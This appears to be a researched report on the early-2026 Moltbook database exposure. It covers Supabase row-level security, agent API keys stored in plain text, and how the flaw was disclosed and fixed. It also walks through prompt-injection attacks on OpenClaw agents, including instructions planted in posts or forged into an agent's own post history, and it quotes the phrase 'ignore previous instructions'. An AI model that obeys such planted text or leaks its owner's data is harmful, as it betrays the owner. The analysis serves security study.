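# The exposed Moltbook database: what Wiz Research found in early 2026

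## How Moltbook's accounts and database worked

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions on a person's behalf, such as posting or running commands. The site is laid out like Reddit, and agents post in topic boards called "submolts", comment, and vote on each other's posts. The site's rules allow people to read but not write. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Within days of the launch, two researchers working separately, Gal Nagli and Jamieson O'Reilly, found that anyone on the internet could read its production database, which held the live site's accounts, messages and posts.

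Nagli is head of threat exposure at Wiz, a New York company that sells cloud security software. When Wiz published its findings in early February, Google had agreed to buy the company but had not completed the purchase. Google (2026) announced the completion on 11 March, and Wiz now belongs to Google Cloud but keeps its own brand. Wiz gains from publicity about exposed databases, so its broader conclusions warrant more caution than its record of the requests it sent and the replies it got.

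### The launch

Sources differ by a day on when Moltbook opened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, wrote on Monday 2 February that Schlicht had launched it "last Wednesday", meaning 28 January. The Washington Times (2026) gave the same date. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of the forum's posts, gives 27 January. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, date the launch to the 28th but collected posts from the 27th onward, so perhaps the site already held some posts a day before most people heard of it.

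Lichtenberg counted more than 10,000 agents on Moltbook after two days. The home page showed 32,912 on 30 January, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026), which is also the best early account of how agents joined. Within five days of Schlicht starting work, the site was claiming 1.5 million, which included every account created, whether or not it ever posted. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, called the forum "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had recently seen. He later called it a "dumpster fire", according to Huamani (2026) in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*.

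Schlicht, who runs the e-commerce company Octane AI, did not program the site himself. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he bought a new Mac mini, installed an AI agent on it, named the agent Clawd Clawderberg after Meta's chief executive, and described to it a Reddit-like network where only agents could post directly. The agent wrote the code. "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook," Schlicht posted on X, in the version that Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reproduces; he had supplied "a vision for the technical architecture" and AI had done the rest. (Kirk (2026), in *Agents run amok*, an article for the identity company Okta, has "one line", a difference of no consequence.)

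This way of working is commonly called vibe coding. A person tells an AI what software to build and uses the code it writes with little or no review. Wiz reports that Schlicht himself applied the term to Moltbook. His post makes clear who wrote the code, but not how much of it he read or tested before other people began to use it.

### How an agent got an account

Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, open-source agent software by the developer Peter Steinberger. It had earlier carried the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, and the second of these gave the forum its own name. OpenClaw users extend their agents with "skills", which are bundles of plain-text instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. Moltbook offered itself to agents as one of these skills, so that joining took very little effort from the owner:

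1. The owner sends the agent a message with the address of an instruction file on Moltbook's site and asks the agent to follow it.
2. The agent downloads that file and a few companion files to the owner's machine. They contain ready-made commands for opening an account, reading posts, writing posts and comments, and starting new boards.
3. The agent sends Moltbook a registration request. As Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe it, this is a single call that requires no login or other proof of identity. Moltbook answers with an agent API key, a secret string that the agent attaches to its later requests.
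4. The agent passes a claim link to its owner. To claim the agent, the owner posts a set text on X, along the lines of "I'm claiming my AI agent" followed by the agent's name, and the agent's profile can then show a public link to the owner's X account.

An account becomes a registered agent after the third step and a claimed agent, one whose human owner has confirmed it, after the fourth. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the human check, which they say also involves email, as a normal part of joining. But *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) treats the link to a person as optional, and the numbers support that reading. On 2 February Luo and colleagues found 20,894 agents that had posted at least once, of which 17,745, or 84.9%, had a linked X account. The remaining 15% had evidently posted without one.

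Anyone who held an agent's API key could use its account for everyday purposes, including posting under its name, because Moltbook could not check whether a request came from a language model, a simple script or a person typing commands. Moltbook stored each key in the same database record as the agent's name, karma (its reputation score), follower count, the token for claiming ownership of the agent and a verification code from registration. A partly masked example published by Wiz shows that the record held the working key as ordinary text. Many services store only a one-way scrambled version of such keys, so that a copy of the table is of little use to a thief.

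### What brought the agents back

OpenClaw runs continuously in the background on its owner's machine, unlike a chatbot, which waits for someone to type. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a built-in timer, the "heartbeat", which by default fires every 30 minutes and sends the agent through a checklist of recurring tasks. Moltbook's instruction file directed each agent to add an item to that checklist. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to download a second file from Moltbook and follow its instructions to look at the feed and perhaps comment or post.

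Willison recorded the four-hour interval on 30 January. Several later accounts give 30 minutes, which is correct for a later period. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who compared archived copies of the file, date the change to 5 February, after Moltbook had closed the hole in its database. An agent that followed the instructions while the database was open would have visited about six times a day.

Agents downloaded the file afresh at each visit, which gave whoever controlled it considerable influence over them. Around 1 March Moltbook rewrote the file and added, among other changes, an instruction not to post just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. They had only four days of data after the change, and the rewrite altered several things at once, so the exact size of the drop should be treated with some caution. It is still hard to explain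 the drop except as agents following the file. Willison had recognized the danger in the first week. If the site's owner turned dishonest, or someone broke in, the agents would keep fetching and following its instructions.

Agents read one another's posts as well as the file. A post can carry a prompt injection, which is text planted for an agent to read and treat as instructions. Language models have no firm boundary between text to read and instructions to follow. Kirk gives the example of an agent whose introductory post on Moltbook described connections to its owner's calendar and smart-home controls. A malicious post might induce such an agent to switch off the lights and turn up the heating.

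The stakes depend on what an agent can access, and OpenClaw agents often have access to a lot. The software can open and manage files on the owner's device, connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, answer email, browse the web and run code. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, lists lasting access to local files and the ability to run commands on the host machine among an OpenClaw agent's capabilities. Some owners bought a separate Mac mini to keep the agent off their main computer but, as Willison pointed out, still connected the agent to their private email.

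Agents' posts offer some indirect evidence of how much information they had about their owners. In a sample of 10,659 agents matched to their owners' X accounts, Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% had published sensitive personal information about the owner that did not appear in the agent's public profile, ranging from job details to health and money troubles. The researchers used a language model to detect these disclosures, so the percentage is an estimate. But a large share of the agents had clearly been used for their owners' work before joining Moltbook, and posted some information from it.

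### Supabase, the publishable key and Row Level Security

On a conventional website, the visitor's browser requests a page from a server, which checks what the visitor may see and is the only part of the system that contacts the database. Supabase, the service that hosted Moltbook's database, lets code in a web page query the database directly over the internet. This saves the developer work, and Wiz notes that Supabase is especially popular for vibe-coded applications because it is easy to set up. When a page queries the database directly, rules inside the database must control what each visitor may see.

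Requests to Supabase carry one of two main kinds of key, publishable or secret. A publishable key identifies the project and sits in the web page's code, where any visitor can find it. *Securing your data*, part of Supabase's developer documentation, states that this key "is not a secret" and that developers must pair it with Row Level Security (RLS). A secret key bypasses RLS, and Supabase tells developers to keep it on their own servers. Expo, which makes tools for building mobile apps, tells its users that anyone with the project's address and publishable key can query the database, so keeping the data private depends on RLS.

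(The publishable key should not be confused with the agent API keys. Moltbook's web page contained one publishable key, the same for every visitor, whereas each agent had an API key of its own, which sat in the database.)

RLS is a set of rules, table by table, that decide which rows a given requester may read or change. Suppose a small forum has a table of three accounts:

| Agent | Owner | Karma | Agent API key |
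|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Ana | 12 | key-a1 |
| Birch | Ben | 340 | key-b2 |
| Cedar | Chloe | 5 | key-c3 |

A stranger copies the publishable key out of the web page and sends the database a request for the name and agent API key of every account. Ben, who has signed in to the forum, sends the same request. What comes back depends entirely on the state of the table, assuming that the developer has left the database's ordinary access permissions open:

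| State of the table | Reply to the stranger | Reply to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| RLS on, with a rule that owners may read their own row | No rows | Birch, key-b2 |
| RLS on, with no rule written yet | No rows | No rows |
| RLS off | All three agents and all three keys | All three agents and all three keys |

In the first case, the rule is a condition that the database tests against each row. Supabase's documentation writes such conditions in the form `auth.uid() = user_id`, meaning that the signed-in requester must be the user recorded in the row. Ben's identity matches on one row. The stranger has not signed in and has no identity to compare, so no row passes. In the second case, access is blocked by default. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that once a developer turns RLS on, a publishable key gives access to no data until the developer creates a rule. When RLS is off, the database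 does not test rows against any rule.

Wiz attributes the exposure to missing row-level security (RLS) policies, Supabase's term for access rules, and traces it to a single configuration setting. Moltbook's tables returned data, which they would not have done with RLS on and no policies, so Wiz's description best fits tables where RLS was not turned on.

The key that Wiz found in the code of Moltbook's web page begins with "sb_publishable_", the prefix that Supabase gives to keys meant to be placed there, so its presence was normal. The agents' keys were in the database, and they were exposed because no rule stopped strangers from requesting them. Some accounts put the fault in the page's code instead. Kirk wrote that Moltbook had "mistakenly included" a key there, and Huamani reported that API keys were visible to anyone who inspected the page source.

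Turning on RLS would have blocked outsiders immediately, but it might not have fully fixed the problem. RLS controls access by row, and Moltbook kept public facts such as an agent's name and karma in the same row as its API key. A rule that let everyone read those rows, so that the web page could display profiles, would also have exposed the keys unless the developer restricted access to particular columns or moved the keys to another table. Developers also have to set permissions for reading and changing data separately.

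When RLS is off, pages load and agents post just as they would under well-written rules, so ordinary use of the site does not reveal the problem. When RLS is on but has no rules, a page that depends on the data tends to break, and someone notices. The first state is more dangerous, and to discover it a developer has to send the request a stranger would send and look at the reply. Supabase advises developers to run such tests, and warns that until the tests pass, they do not know whether their rules do what they intended.

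## How outsiders could read the database and act as any agent

Nagli's team at Wiz got into Moltbook's database by reading code that the site sent to every visitor, then sending the database a series of ordinary web requests. They did this without logging in, guessing a password or running any special software.

### From the web page to the agents' keys

Modern web pages load JavaScript files, which contain the code that the browser runs to fetch and display content, and often settings as well. In one of Moltbook's files, Wiz found the address and publishable key of the site's Supabase project. Supabase intends this key to be visible, so, as Wiz acknowledged, finding it did not by itself show that the database was exposed. That depended on what the database allowed an outsider with the key to do.

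Wiz tested this by requesting the names and agent API keys of three accounts. The database returned working keys, including those of some of the site's most popular agents. If Moltbook had turned on RLS, the database would have returned an empty list or refused the request. Wiz says it found the publishable key within minutes, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1364* reports that reaching the data took under three minutes.

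At this point Wiz knew of one table and wanted to know what else was there. It learned this in two ways:

- **Error messages.** Wiz asked for tables whose names it had guessed, such as "users". When no such table existed, the error message hinted at the names of real ones.
- **GraphQL.** This is a query language that offers a second way into the same database. It has a feature called introspection, which lets a program request a description of all the data available. Developers use it to find their way around an unfamiliar system, and it serves an intruder equally well.

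Wiz used these to map the whole database and counted about 4.75 million exposed records. The total presumably includes posts and votes, which were already public, so it overstates the amount of private data.

Neither technique would have revealed anyone's secrets if RLS had been on, because knowing a table's name doesn't give access to its rows. With RLS off, outsiders could use the names to find and read the data. Wiz called its review "non-intrusive" and likened it to normal browsing, which describes the first step better than the later ones.

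### What the tables held

Four of the tables held most of the sensitive information. The counts are Wiz's.

| Table | Contents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Agent API keys, claim tokens, verification codes | About 1.5 million accounts |
| Owners | Email addresses, X handles and names | More than 17,000 people |
| Private messages | Text of conversations between agents | 4,060 conversations |
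| Early-access sign-ups | Email addresses of people interested in a planned product for developers | 29,631 addresses |

Wiz also lists tables for site administrators, notifications, votes, follows, identity checks and developers' apps among those that Moltbook later had to secure.

The agents table also exposed the claim tokens and verification codes that Moltbook used to connect a new agent with its human owner. O'Reilly told Gizmodo for *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* that owners had verified only a little over 16,000 agents. An attacker could have used the codes to hijack any of the other 1.47 million before the rightful owner finished setting up. Anyone could register agents in bulk, so most of the unclaimed accounts probably had no owner waiting to claim them. But the danger was real for a person who had just sent an agent to Moltbook and not yet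 posted the claim on X.

Reports differ on the number of email addresses. Wiz gives 35,000, Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000, and a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management mentions the addresses of "more than 6,000 owners". These figures probably count different groups of people. Adding 6,000 owners to the 29,631 sign-ups gives about 35,600, close to Wiz's total, and the sign-ups alone round to 30,000.

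This reconciliation is an inference, since Wiz does not show its calculation, and it assumes that few people appear in both tables. It is supported by the fact that Wiz requested only rows with a non-empty email field from the owners table, which suggests that some owners had no address on file. If all 17,000 owners had supplied one, the total would have been more than 46,000. If the inference is right, about five in six of the exposed addresses came from the sign-up list for the developer product, and the people on that list did not necessarily own an agent.

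The private messages were fewer but in some cases more damaging. Moltbook stored them unencrypted, and some contained OpenAI API keys, which let anyone who had them use OpenAI's models at the owner's expense. Wiz says users had shared such credentials assuming that direct messages were private. Even if Moltbook closed its database, only the key's owner or OpenAI could cancel an exposed key, and the owner first had to learn that an agent had put it in a message.

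Agents also posted credentials publicly, where anyone could read them without exploiting the database flaw. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of Moltbook's posts and comments, found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents. At least one had the format of a key for Anthropic's models. Because this kind of search only matches patterns of characters, some of the strings may be made-up examples. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who ran a similar search, warned that they often had too little context to judge whether generic keys and passwords were real. The figure of 572 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of working keys in the strings found. The finding still suggests that some of the keys in private messages would have been at risk even on a properly secured site, because the agents handling them were careless about where they put them.

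### Why reading a key was enough to use it

Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, described the agent API keys as the bots' "passwords". The comparison is a good one, except that Moltbook stored the keys in plain text, which a competent website does not do with passwords. Anyone who read a key could use it at once.

Many services instead store a scrambled version of each key, called a hash. A hash function is a calculation that is easy to perform and practically impossible to reverse. If the example forum above worked this way, the site would give Ben's agent, Birch, the key key-b2, run it through the hash function, and keep only the result, say 7d41. When a request arrived with key-b2, the site would repeat the calculation, get 7d41 again and accept the request. A thief who copied the table would get only 7d41, and sending that to the site would fail because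 the site would hash it and get a different result.

Attackers can sometimes recover a password from its hash by trying millions of likely guesses. Guessing fails against a long random key, so hashing protects API keys better than it protects the passwords people choose. NHIMG, a company that sells training in managing credentials for software, recommends hashing, among other measures, in response to the Moltbook case.

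If Moltbook had stored only hashes of the keys, a stranger who could only read the agents table would not have obtained 1.5 million working keys. The claim tokens would have needed hashing too. Hashing could not have protected email addresses and messages, because a site has to be able to read them in order to use them.

Hashing would also have been a weak defence against someone who could change the table. Wiz reports that outsiders could write to every table, and the test it published changed a post. If the keys had been hashed, an outsider could have registered a new agent and copied its hash over Birch's, and the new agent's key would then probably have opened Birch's account. Ben might have noticed, because Birch's own key would have stopped working. With the keys in plain text, a thief could use an account without interrupting its owner's access.

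### Posting under another agent's name

The flaw directly let outsiders post as an agent on Moltbook and rewrite what other agents read there. It might also have let them influence what an agent did on its owner's machine, depending on how the agent responded. Several reports said the flaw gave strangers "control" of agents, which could mean any of these three powers.

The first press report of the exposure, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, has a headline that could be read as meaning all three. Its narrower opening paragraph describes people taking control of agents "to post whatever they want", which is well established. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026), 404 Media checked that the keys were accessible and then, with O'Reilly's permission, made a change to O'Reilly's Moltbook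 account.

With an agent's key, an outsider could post, comment and send private messages as that agent, and Moltbook would treat all of it as genuine. The accounts at risk included those with the most karma. O'Reilly gave the example of Andrej Karpathy's agent, whose account might have been used to post fake opinions on AI safety, cryptocurrency scam promotions or inflammatory political statements. O'Reilly doubted that a correction would ever reach everyone who had seen them. Kirk also thought cryptocurrency fraud was a likely use for a popular agent's account.

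However, the key gave no access to the agent itself. The agent runs on its owner's computer and sends the key when it contacts Moltbook. The key can't be used to log in to that computer, read the owner's email or give the agent orders. Someone who stole it could act as the agent only on Moltbook, while the real agent kept running as before.

### Rewriting what other agents read

Wiz also found that outsiders could change existing posts with only the publishable key from the web page, and confirmed this by editing a live one. Replacing every agent's key would therefore not have stopped the editing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* lists editing posts among the things a stolen agent token allowed, which obscures the fact that no agent token was needed.

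For an attacker, editing an old post has advantages over writing a new one. A new post starts with no votes and may go unread, but an edited post keeps its author, votes and place on the page, so an attacker could choose one that many agents were already reading. If outsiders could also alter votes, as Wiz's account implies, they could have pushed their own post to the top. Wiz concluded that the exposure raised doubts about all of the site's posts, votes and karma scores from the period when the database was open.

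Wiz considers this ability to write a far greater risk than the data leak alone. That seems right for Moltbook as a whole, since the forum consisted almost entirely of posts that agents read and answered. But the leak might have been the greater risk for a person whose OpenAI key was in a private message.

(Control of Moltbook's instruction file would have been more powerful than control of any post, but Wiz does not report being able to change it. Its findings concern the database, and the file is not among the tables that it lists.)

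### Influencing an agent on its owner's machine

An attacker could affect things beyond Moltbook only if a prompt injection succeeded. The agent had to visit the site and read the planted text, and its language model had to treat that text as an instruction rather than as something another agent had written. The agent also needed a way to carry out the instruction, such as access to its owner's files or email, and the owner must not have blocked the action or required approval for it.

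There is good reason to think this could happen. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers attacked OpenClaw agents with prompt injections and false entries in the agents' stored memories. The attacks changed which skills the agents used and how they behaved, and the researchers could read and alter the memories. The experiments don't show how often such an attack, delivered through a Moltbook post, would have worked against agents with different models, settings and permissions.

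Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. Nolan explains that one malicious message can then be enough to make an agent hand over its owner's data or empty a cryptocurrency wallet without the owner realizing. Many OpenClaw agents could already access private data and send information out before they joined Moltbook, and the forum exposed them to untrusted content. Ordinary protections on the computer are of limited use here. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the security researcher Nathan Hamiel, who pointed out that such agents operate as the user, above the barriers that normally keep one program away from another's data.

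Roytburg also wrote that "potentially millions of agents" could pick up instructions from a post and act on them automatically. That estimate is too high. Luo and colleagues counted only about 21,000 agents that had posted by 2 February. Some others may have read without posting, so it is uncertain how many agents a post could reach, but Wiz's phrase, "thousands of AI agents", fits the evidence much better. Only some of the agents that read a post would have followed its instructions.

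### Instructions in an agent's own history

O'Reilly described to Gizmodo an attack that would have combined a stolen key with a prompt injection. The attacker would use the key to post as the victim's agent and hide instructions in the post. When the real agent next connected, it would read its post history, mistake the planted text for its own, and follow the instructions. "The agent's trust in its own continuity becomes the attack vector," said O'Reilly, who also imagined the same attack on hundreds of thousands of agents at once.

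The idea is plausible because a language model does not remember earlier sessions by itself. It relies on the records its software gives it, and a post under its own account name looks like one of them. An agent told to distrust strangers' posts might still trust posts under its own name. An attacker with write access could also have achieved the same result by editing one of the agent's real posts, without using its key.

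However, O'Reilly offered this as a warning and did not report trying it. It would work only on agents that reread their old posts and rely on them to some extent. An agent with a separate log on its owner's machine could in principle notice a post it had no record of writing, if it were set up to check. The figure of hundreds of thousands is doubtful for the same reason as Roytburg's millions, since most registered agents showed no sign of activity.

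No source documents an attack of this kind through the exposed database, or any case in which someone used the flaw to make an agent act on its owner's machine. The AI Incident Database records only potential impersonation and manipulation. NHIMG later wrote that nobody had publicly identified a malicious attacker, and it found no confirmation that anyone besides the researchers had copied the database in bulk.

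There is some evidence that people used the simplest of the three powers. NHIMG cites a March TechCrunch report that people had used the unprotected credentials to post as other agents, and that some of Moltbook's alarming viral posts came about this way. The supporting quotation is from Ian Ahl, chief technology officer of the security company Permiso, who said that "you could grab any token you wanted" and pretend to be another agent. His statement describes what was possible but doesn't identify a particular post made this way. People could also pass as an AI more easily by registering their own account and writing the posts themselves.

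Prompt injections appeared on Moltbook, but as far as anyone has shown, they arrived in ordinary posts. Permiso found agents telling others to delete their accounts, promoting schemes to drive up the price of cryptocurrencies, and claiming false authority. SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* quotes Permiso's conclusion that those responsible were "not attacking the infrastructure" but the agents directly. *Agents in the Wild* counted 5,105 matches for attempts to manipulate agents, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Some of these may come from agents discussing prompt injection, so the number of real attempts is probably lower.

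The lack of a documented attack is weaker evidence that none happened than it would be for a bank or an email provider, because readers couldn't tell a post made with a stolen key from one made by the agent itself. Tech Newsday reported that nobody could therefore know how many of Moltbook's recent posts came from agents and how many came from outsiders using the flaw.

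## How the flaw was reported and closed

O'Reilly and Wiz both told Schlicht about the open database on the weekend of 31 January, and Moltbook had closed it by 01:00 UTC on 1 February. 404 Media published O'Reilly's findings first, on 31 January. Wiz published its own on 2 February and says it found the flaw independently.

### Two reports to the same person

O'Reilly, whom Reuters describes as an Australia-based security specialist, was already in touch with Schlicht about a different flaw in Moltbook, which he had used to trick Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, into signing up for an account. 404 Media reports that when O'Reilly offered to help fix that flaw, Schlicht replied, "I'm just going to give everything to AI", and asked him to send whatever he had. O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI and contacted xAI. A day passed without another reply, and he then came across the open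 database.

Gizmodo gives no date for Schlicht's remark and presents it as a response to O'Reilly's findings in general, so readers could take it as a reply to the database report. 404 Media's order of events suggests that Schlicht made the remark a day earlier, about the Grok flaw.

According to BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication*, O'Reilly then spent several hours trying to reach Moltbook's founders through social media before he got through to Schlicht on X. The AI Times' *Moltbook Database Exposed* (2026) adds that O'Reilly, after getting no response, posted publicly that Moltbook was "exposing their entire database to the public with no protection". The AI Times is an obscure site and doesn't give the time of the post, but the wording implies that the database was still open. A public post puts pressure on an unresponsive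 owner, but it also alerts anyone who might want to copy the data before the owner acts.

The database had been closed by the time 404 Media published its article. Schlicht had not answered the outlet's request for comment, but he had asked O'Reilly for help securing the site.

It is uncertain who told Schlicht about the database first. Wiz sent its first message at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, but no source gives a time for O'Reilly's report. 404 Media saw the agent keys while they were still readable, and by Wiz's timeline the table of keys closed at 23:29, so O'Reilly must have found the flaw before then. If he had already spent several hours looking for Schlicht, he may well have been ahead of Wiz. BeyondMachines links the fix to O'Reilly's instructions, and Wiz links it to its own help. Schlicht was probably dealing with both within the same few hours, so both accounts could be right.

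O'Reilly gave the first public warning and explained why the stolen keys would be hard to replace. Wiz found that outsiders could also change data, and that private messages and email addresses were exposed. It also published a timeline, the best record of how the database was closed.

### Three hours of fixes

All times below are Wiz's, in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz sends Schlicht a direct message on X |
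| 22:06 | Wiz reports that outsiders can read the agents table |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that outsiders can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks those changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables: early-access sign-ups, identity checks and developers' apps |
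| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the last tables |

The last fix came two hours and 54 minutes after the report. The agents' keys stayed readable for 83 minutes of that time, and the private messages for just over two hours. This was a quick response for a Saturday, and for a site that one person had set up within the past week.

Closing the flaw took several rounds because a developer turns on Row Level Security separately for each table. According to BeyondMachines, O'Reilly recommended that Schlicht run `ALTER TABLE agents ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`, which protects only the agents table. O'Reilly told 404 Media that two statements in SQL, the language used to instruct databases, would have protected the keys. The second would be a rule letting owners see their own agents' data. Those statements would have been enough for the keys, but Wiz names ten tables that Moltbook had to close to readers,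 and Moltbook also had to stop outsiders from editing posts.

Posts needed different treatment because everyone was supposed to read them. In the example forum, the developer needs a rule that lets Ana, Ben and any stranger read Birch's posts without letting strangers change them. Moltbook's first two rounds of fixes hid tables that outsiders should never have seen. Posts rightly stayed readable, but they also stayed editable until Wiz pointed this out.

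The last round of fixes is harder to excuse, because Moltbook could see a full list of its own tables at any time. Wiz, as an outsider, had to probe for them and found the sign-up list only through GraphQL. Yet Moltbook's fixes closely followed Wiz's discoveries, which suggests that whoever made the fixes, Schlicht or his AI, worked from Wiz's messages instead of going through the list. Checking every table in the first round could have protected the 29,631 sign-up addresses an hour and a half sooner. Wiz is more forgiving and describes such repeated rounds as common on new platforms.

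### Copied keys and the reset

Closing the tables stopped outsiders from reading any more keys, but the keys they had already copied still worked. A stranger who had copied Birch's key, key-b2, on Saturday night could still post as Birch on Sunday morning. To stop this, Moltbook had to replace key-b2 and get the new key to Ben's agent without giving it to the stranger.

Replacing the keys was the difficult step because Moltbook had no login page for owners and no way to recover a lost account. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that if Schlicht replaced them all, he would be "effectively locking all the agents out", with no way to send them new keys unless he had recorded a contact method for each owner.

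BeyondMachines reports two solutions that O'Reilly proposed:

- **A one-time exchange.** For a limited period, each agent could trade its old key for a new one. This would work automatically for agents whose owners had never given Moltbook an address. But a thief with the old key could make the trade first, and would then hold the only valid key.
- **New keys by email.** A thief who had only the old key would get nothing. But Moltbook would need a correct address for every owner, and because outsiders had been able to change the tables, it would also have to check that nobody had altered the addresses.

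The lockout problem was less severe for claimed agents, since Moltbook had their owners' X accounts and could have asked the owners to post a new code. It probably had no contact details for most of the other accounts, but many of those had never posted, so cancelling their keys would have done little harm.

Schlicht then stopped responding, and O'Reilly told Gizmodo that he assumed the keys had not been replaced. Two later accounts contradict that assumption. In early February, Barry wrote in *Moltbook's AI Agent Internet Falls Apart Over Simple Security Flaw* that Moltbook had gone offline temporarily during the repair and that all agent keys had been "force-reset". In March, The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* gave nearly the same account and attributed the reset to Schlicht. The accounts are similar enough that they may share a source, and neither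 quotes Schlicht or Moltbook on the point.

The most detailed account is in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), by a Tsinghua University researcher who used the interruption to study agents' posting habits. The paper reports that Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours and restarted at about 13:25 UTC on 3 February with every agent's key reset. As O'Reilly had predicted, the reset locked agents out, and their owners had to reconnect them by hand.

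Li gives two dates for when the site went offline: 31 January at 17:35 UTC in the methods section, and 1 February in the introduction. The second is almost certainly right, because Wiz first contacted Schlicht four hours after 17:35 on 31 January and was still editing a live post that night. If the site went down at 17:35 on 1 February and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, the outage lasted 43 hours and 50 minutes. The earlier date would make it nearly 68 hours.

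If so, the outage began more than 16 hours after Moltbook closed the last table, and Barry and The Next Web would be wrong that the site went down so Moltbook could patch the hole. Replacing the keys is a more likely reason. It would also explain O'Reilly's assumption. Gizmodo's article mentions Wiz's report of Monday 2 February, so he may have been speaking while the reset was still under way.

Some activity seems to have continued on the site during the outage. Li's own data include 101 comments from four very active accounts on 2 February, which fell wholly within it. *MoltNet* (2026), which combined several collections of Moltbook data, lists four of them as having data for the same day. Perhaps some agents could still post, or some timestamps are wrong.

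The reset may also have been incomplete. Li writes in one passage that agents running on a timer needed no manual reconfiguration and returned before the others, which is hard to reconcile with a reset that disconnected everyone. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain. Together, the three accounts make it likely that Moltbook replaced the agents' keys by 3 February, but they don't show how it delivered the new keys or whether it also replaced the exposed claim tokens.

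### Wiz's test on a live post

Wiz changed the site during what it called a "non-intrusive" review. To confirm that outsiders could edit posts, Nagli replaced the title and text of an existing one with "@galnagli - responsible disclosure test". He evidently meant to restore the original, but couldn't once Moltbook blocked outside changes, as he had asked. Wiz says Moltbook deleted the content a few hours later and thanked Wiz for its report.

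There are good arguments for running the test. An actual change is stronger evidence of write access than a reply that seems to permit it, and write access was the most dangerous part of the flaw. Nagli signed the edit, and the new text contained nothing an agent might follow as an instruction. Moltbook closed the hole within 13 minutes of Wiz finding it.

But Wiz does not say whose post it was. If it belonged to someone else, the test destroyed a stranger's post, at least on the public site. Nagli could have proved the same thing without that risk by using the publishable key to edit a post from his own account. 404 Media was more careful, since it changed only O'Reilly's account and had his permission.

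Wiz also read private data. It found OpenAI keys in agents' messages and requested owners' email addresses. It had to read some of this data to tell Moltbook what was exposed, and its published requests for keys and addresses asked for only three and five rows, respectively. It is unclear how much Wiz retrieved in total. The company says it has deleted everything it accessed during the research and while checking the fixes. Nobody outside Wiz has confirmed this, and doing so would be difficult.

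Wiz published its report only after all the tables were secured, and partly masked the agent key it printed as an example. It printed the project's address and publishable key in full, which was reasonable once the access rules were in place.

### Misuse by others and notice to users

Anyone who looked in the right place before 31 January could have found the same flaw as O'Reilly and Wiz. No source establishes when the tables first became readable. If they were readable from launch, outsiders had three or four days to copy the agents' keys before the first fix.

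The most specific claim of misuse concerns a viral post in which an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language. The Next Web states that researchers confirmed the post came from a person who had exploited the database flaw to use an agent's credentials, but it does not name the researchers or describe their evidence. If the claim is right, at least one person used the flaw for more than testing. Other viral material did not require a stolen key. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

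The OECD's *Moltbook AI Social Network Hit by Major Security Breach and Scams*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the case as a "hazard" because no actual harm had been reported. An AI wrote the entry from news coverage, so it adds little to that coverage. Searching Moltbook's access logs for bulk downloads would provide far better evidence, but there is no public sign that Moltbook did this.

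There is also no record of Moltbook writing to the people affected. Schlicht did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Next Web says that he acknowledged the flaw, but doesn't say where or to whom. Owners whose agents stopped working would have noticed the reset, but they would not have learned from it that a stranger might have read their messages. People on the sign-up list who had no agent had no reason to notice anything. Moltbook held their email addresses and could have written to them. Owners whose agents had put OpenAI keys in private messages most urgently needed a warning, since the reset did not cancel those keys.

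### Security after the reset and the sale to Meta

The reset did not establish who was behind an account. O'Reilly believed that Moltbook had also not fixed the verification flaw he had used with Grok. Later in February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle in garbled text before posting. It reasoned that a language model could read the text faster than a person, but a person could still pass by having an AI solve the puzzle.

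*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that by late March Moltbook was limiting requests to about 100 a minute but still did not verify whether an agent was really an AI acting on its own. That limit stops only the fastest scripts. On 5 February, two days after the restart, the four accounts in Li's data posted 118,199 comments between them, or about 20 a minute each.

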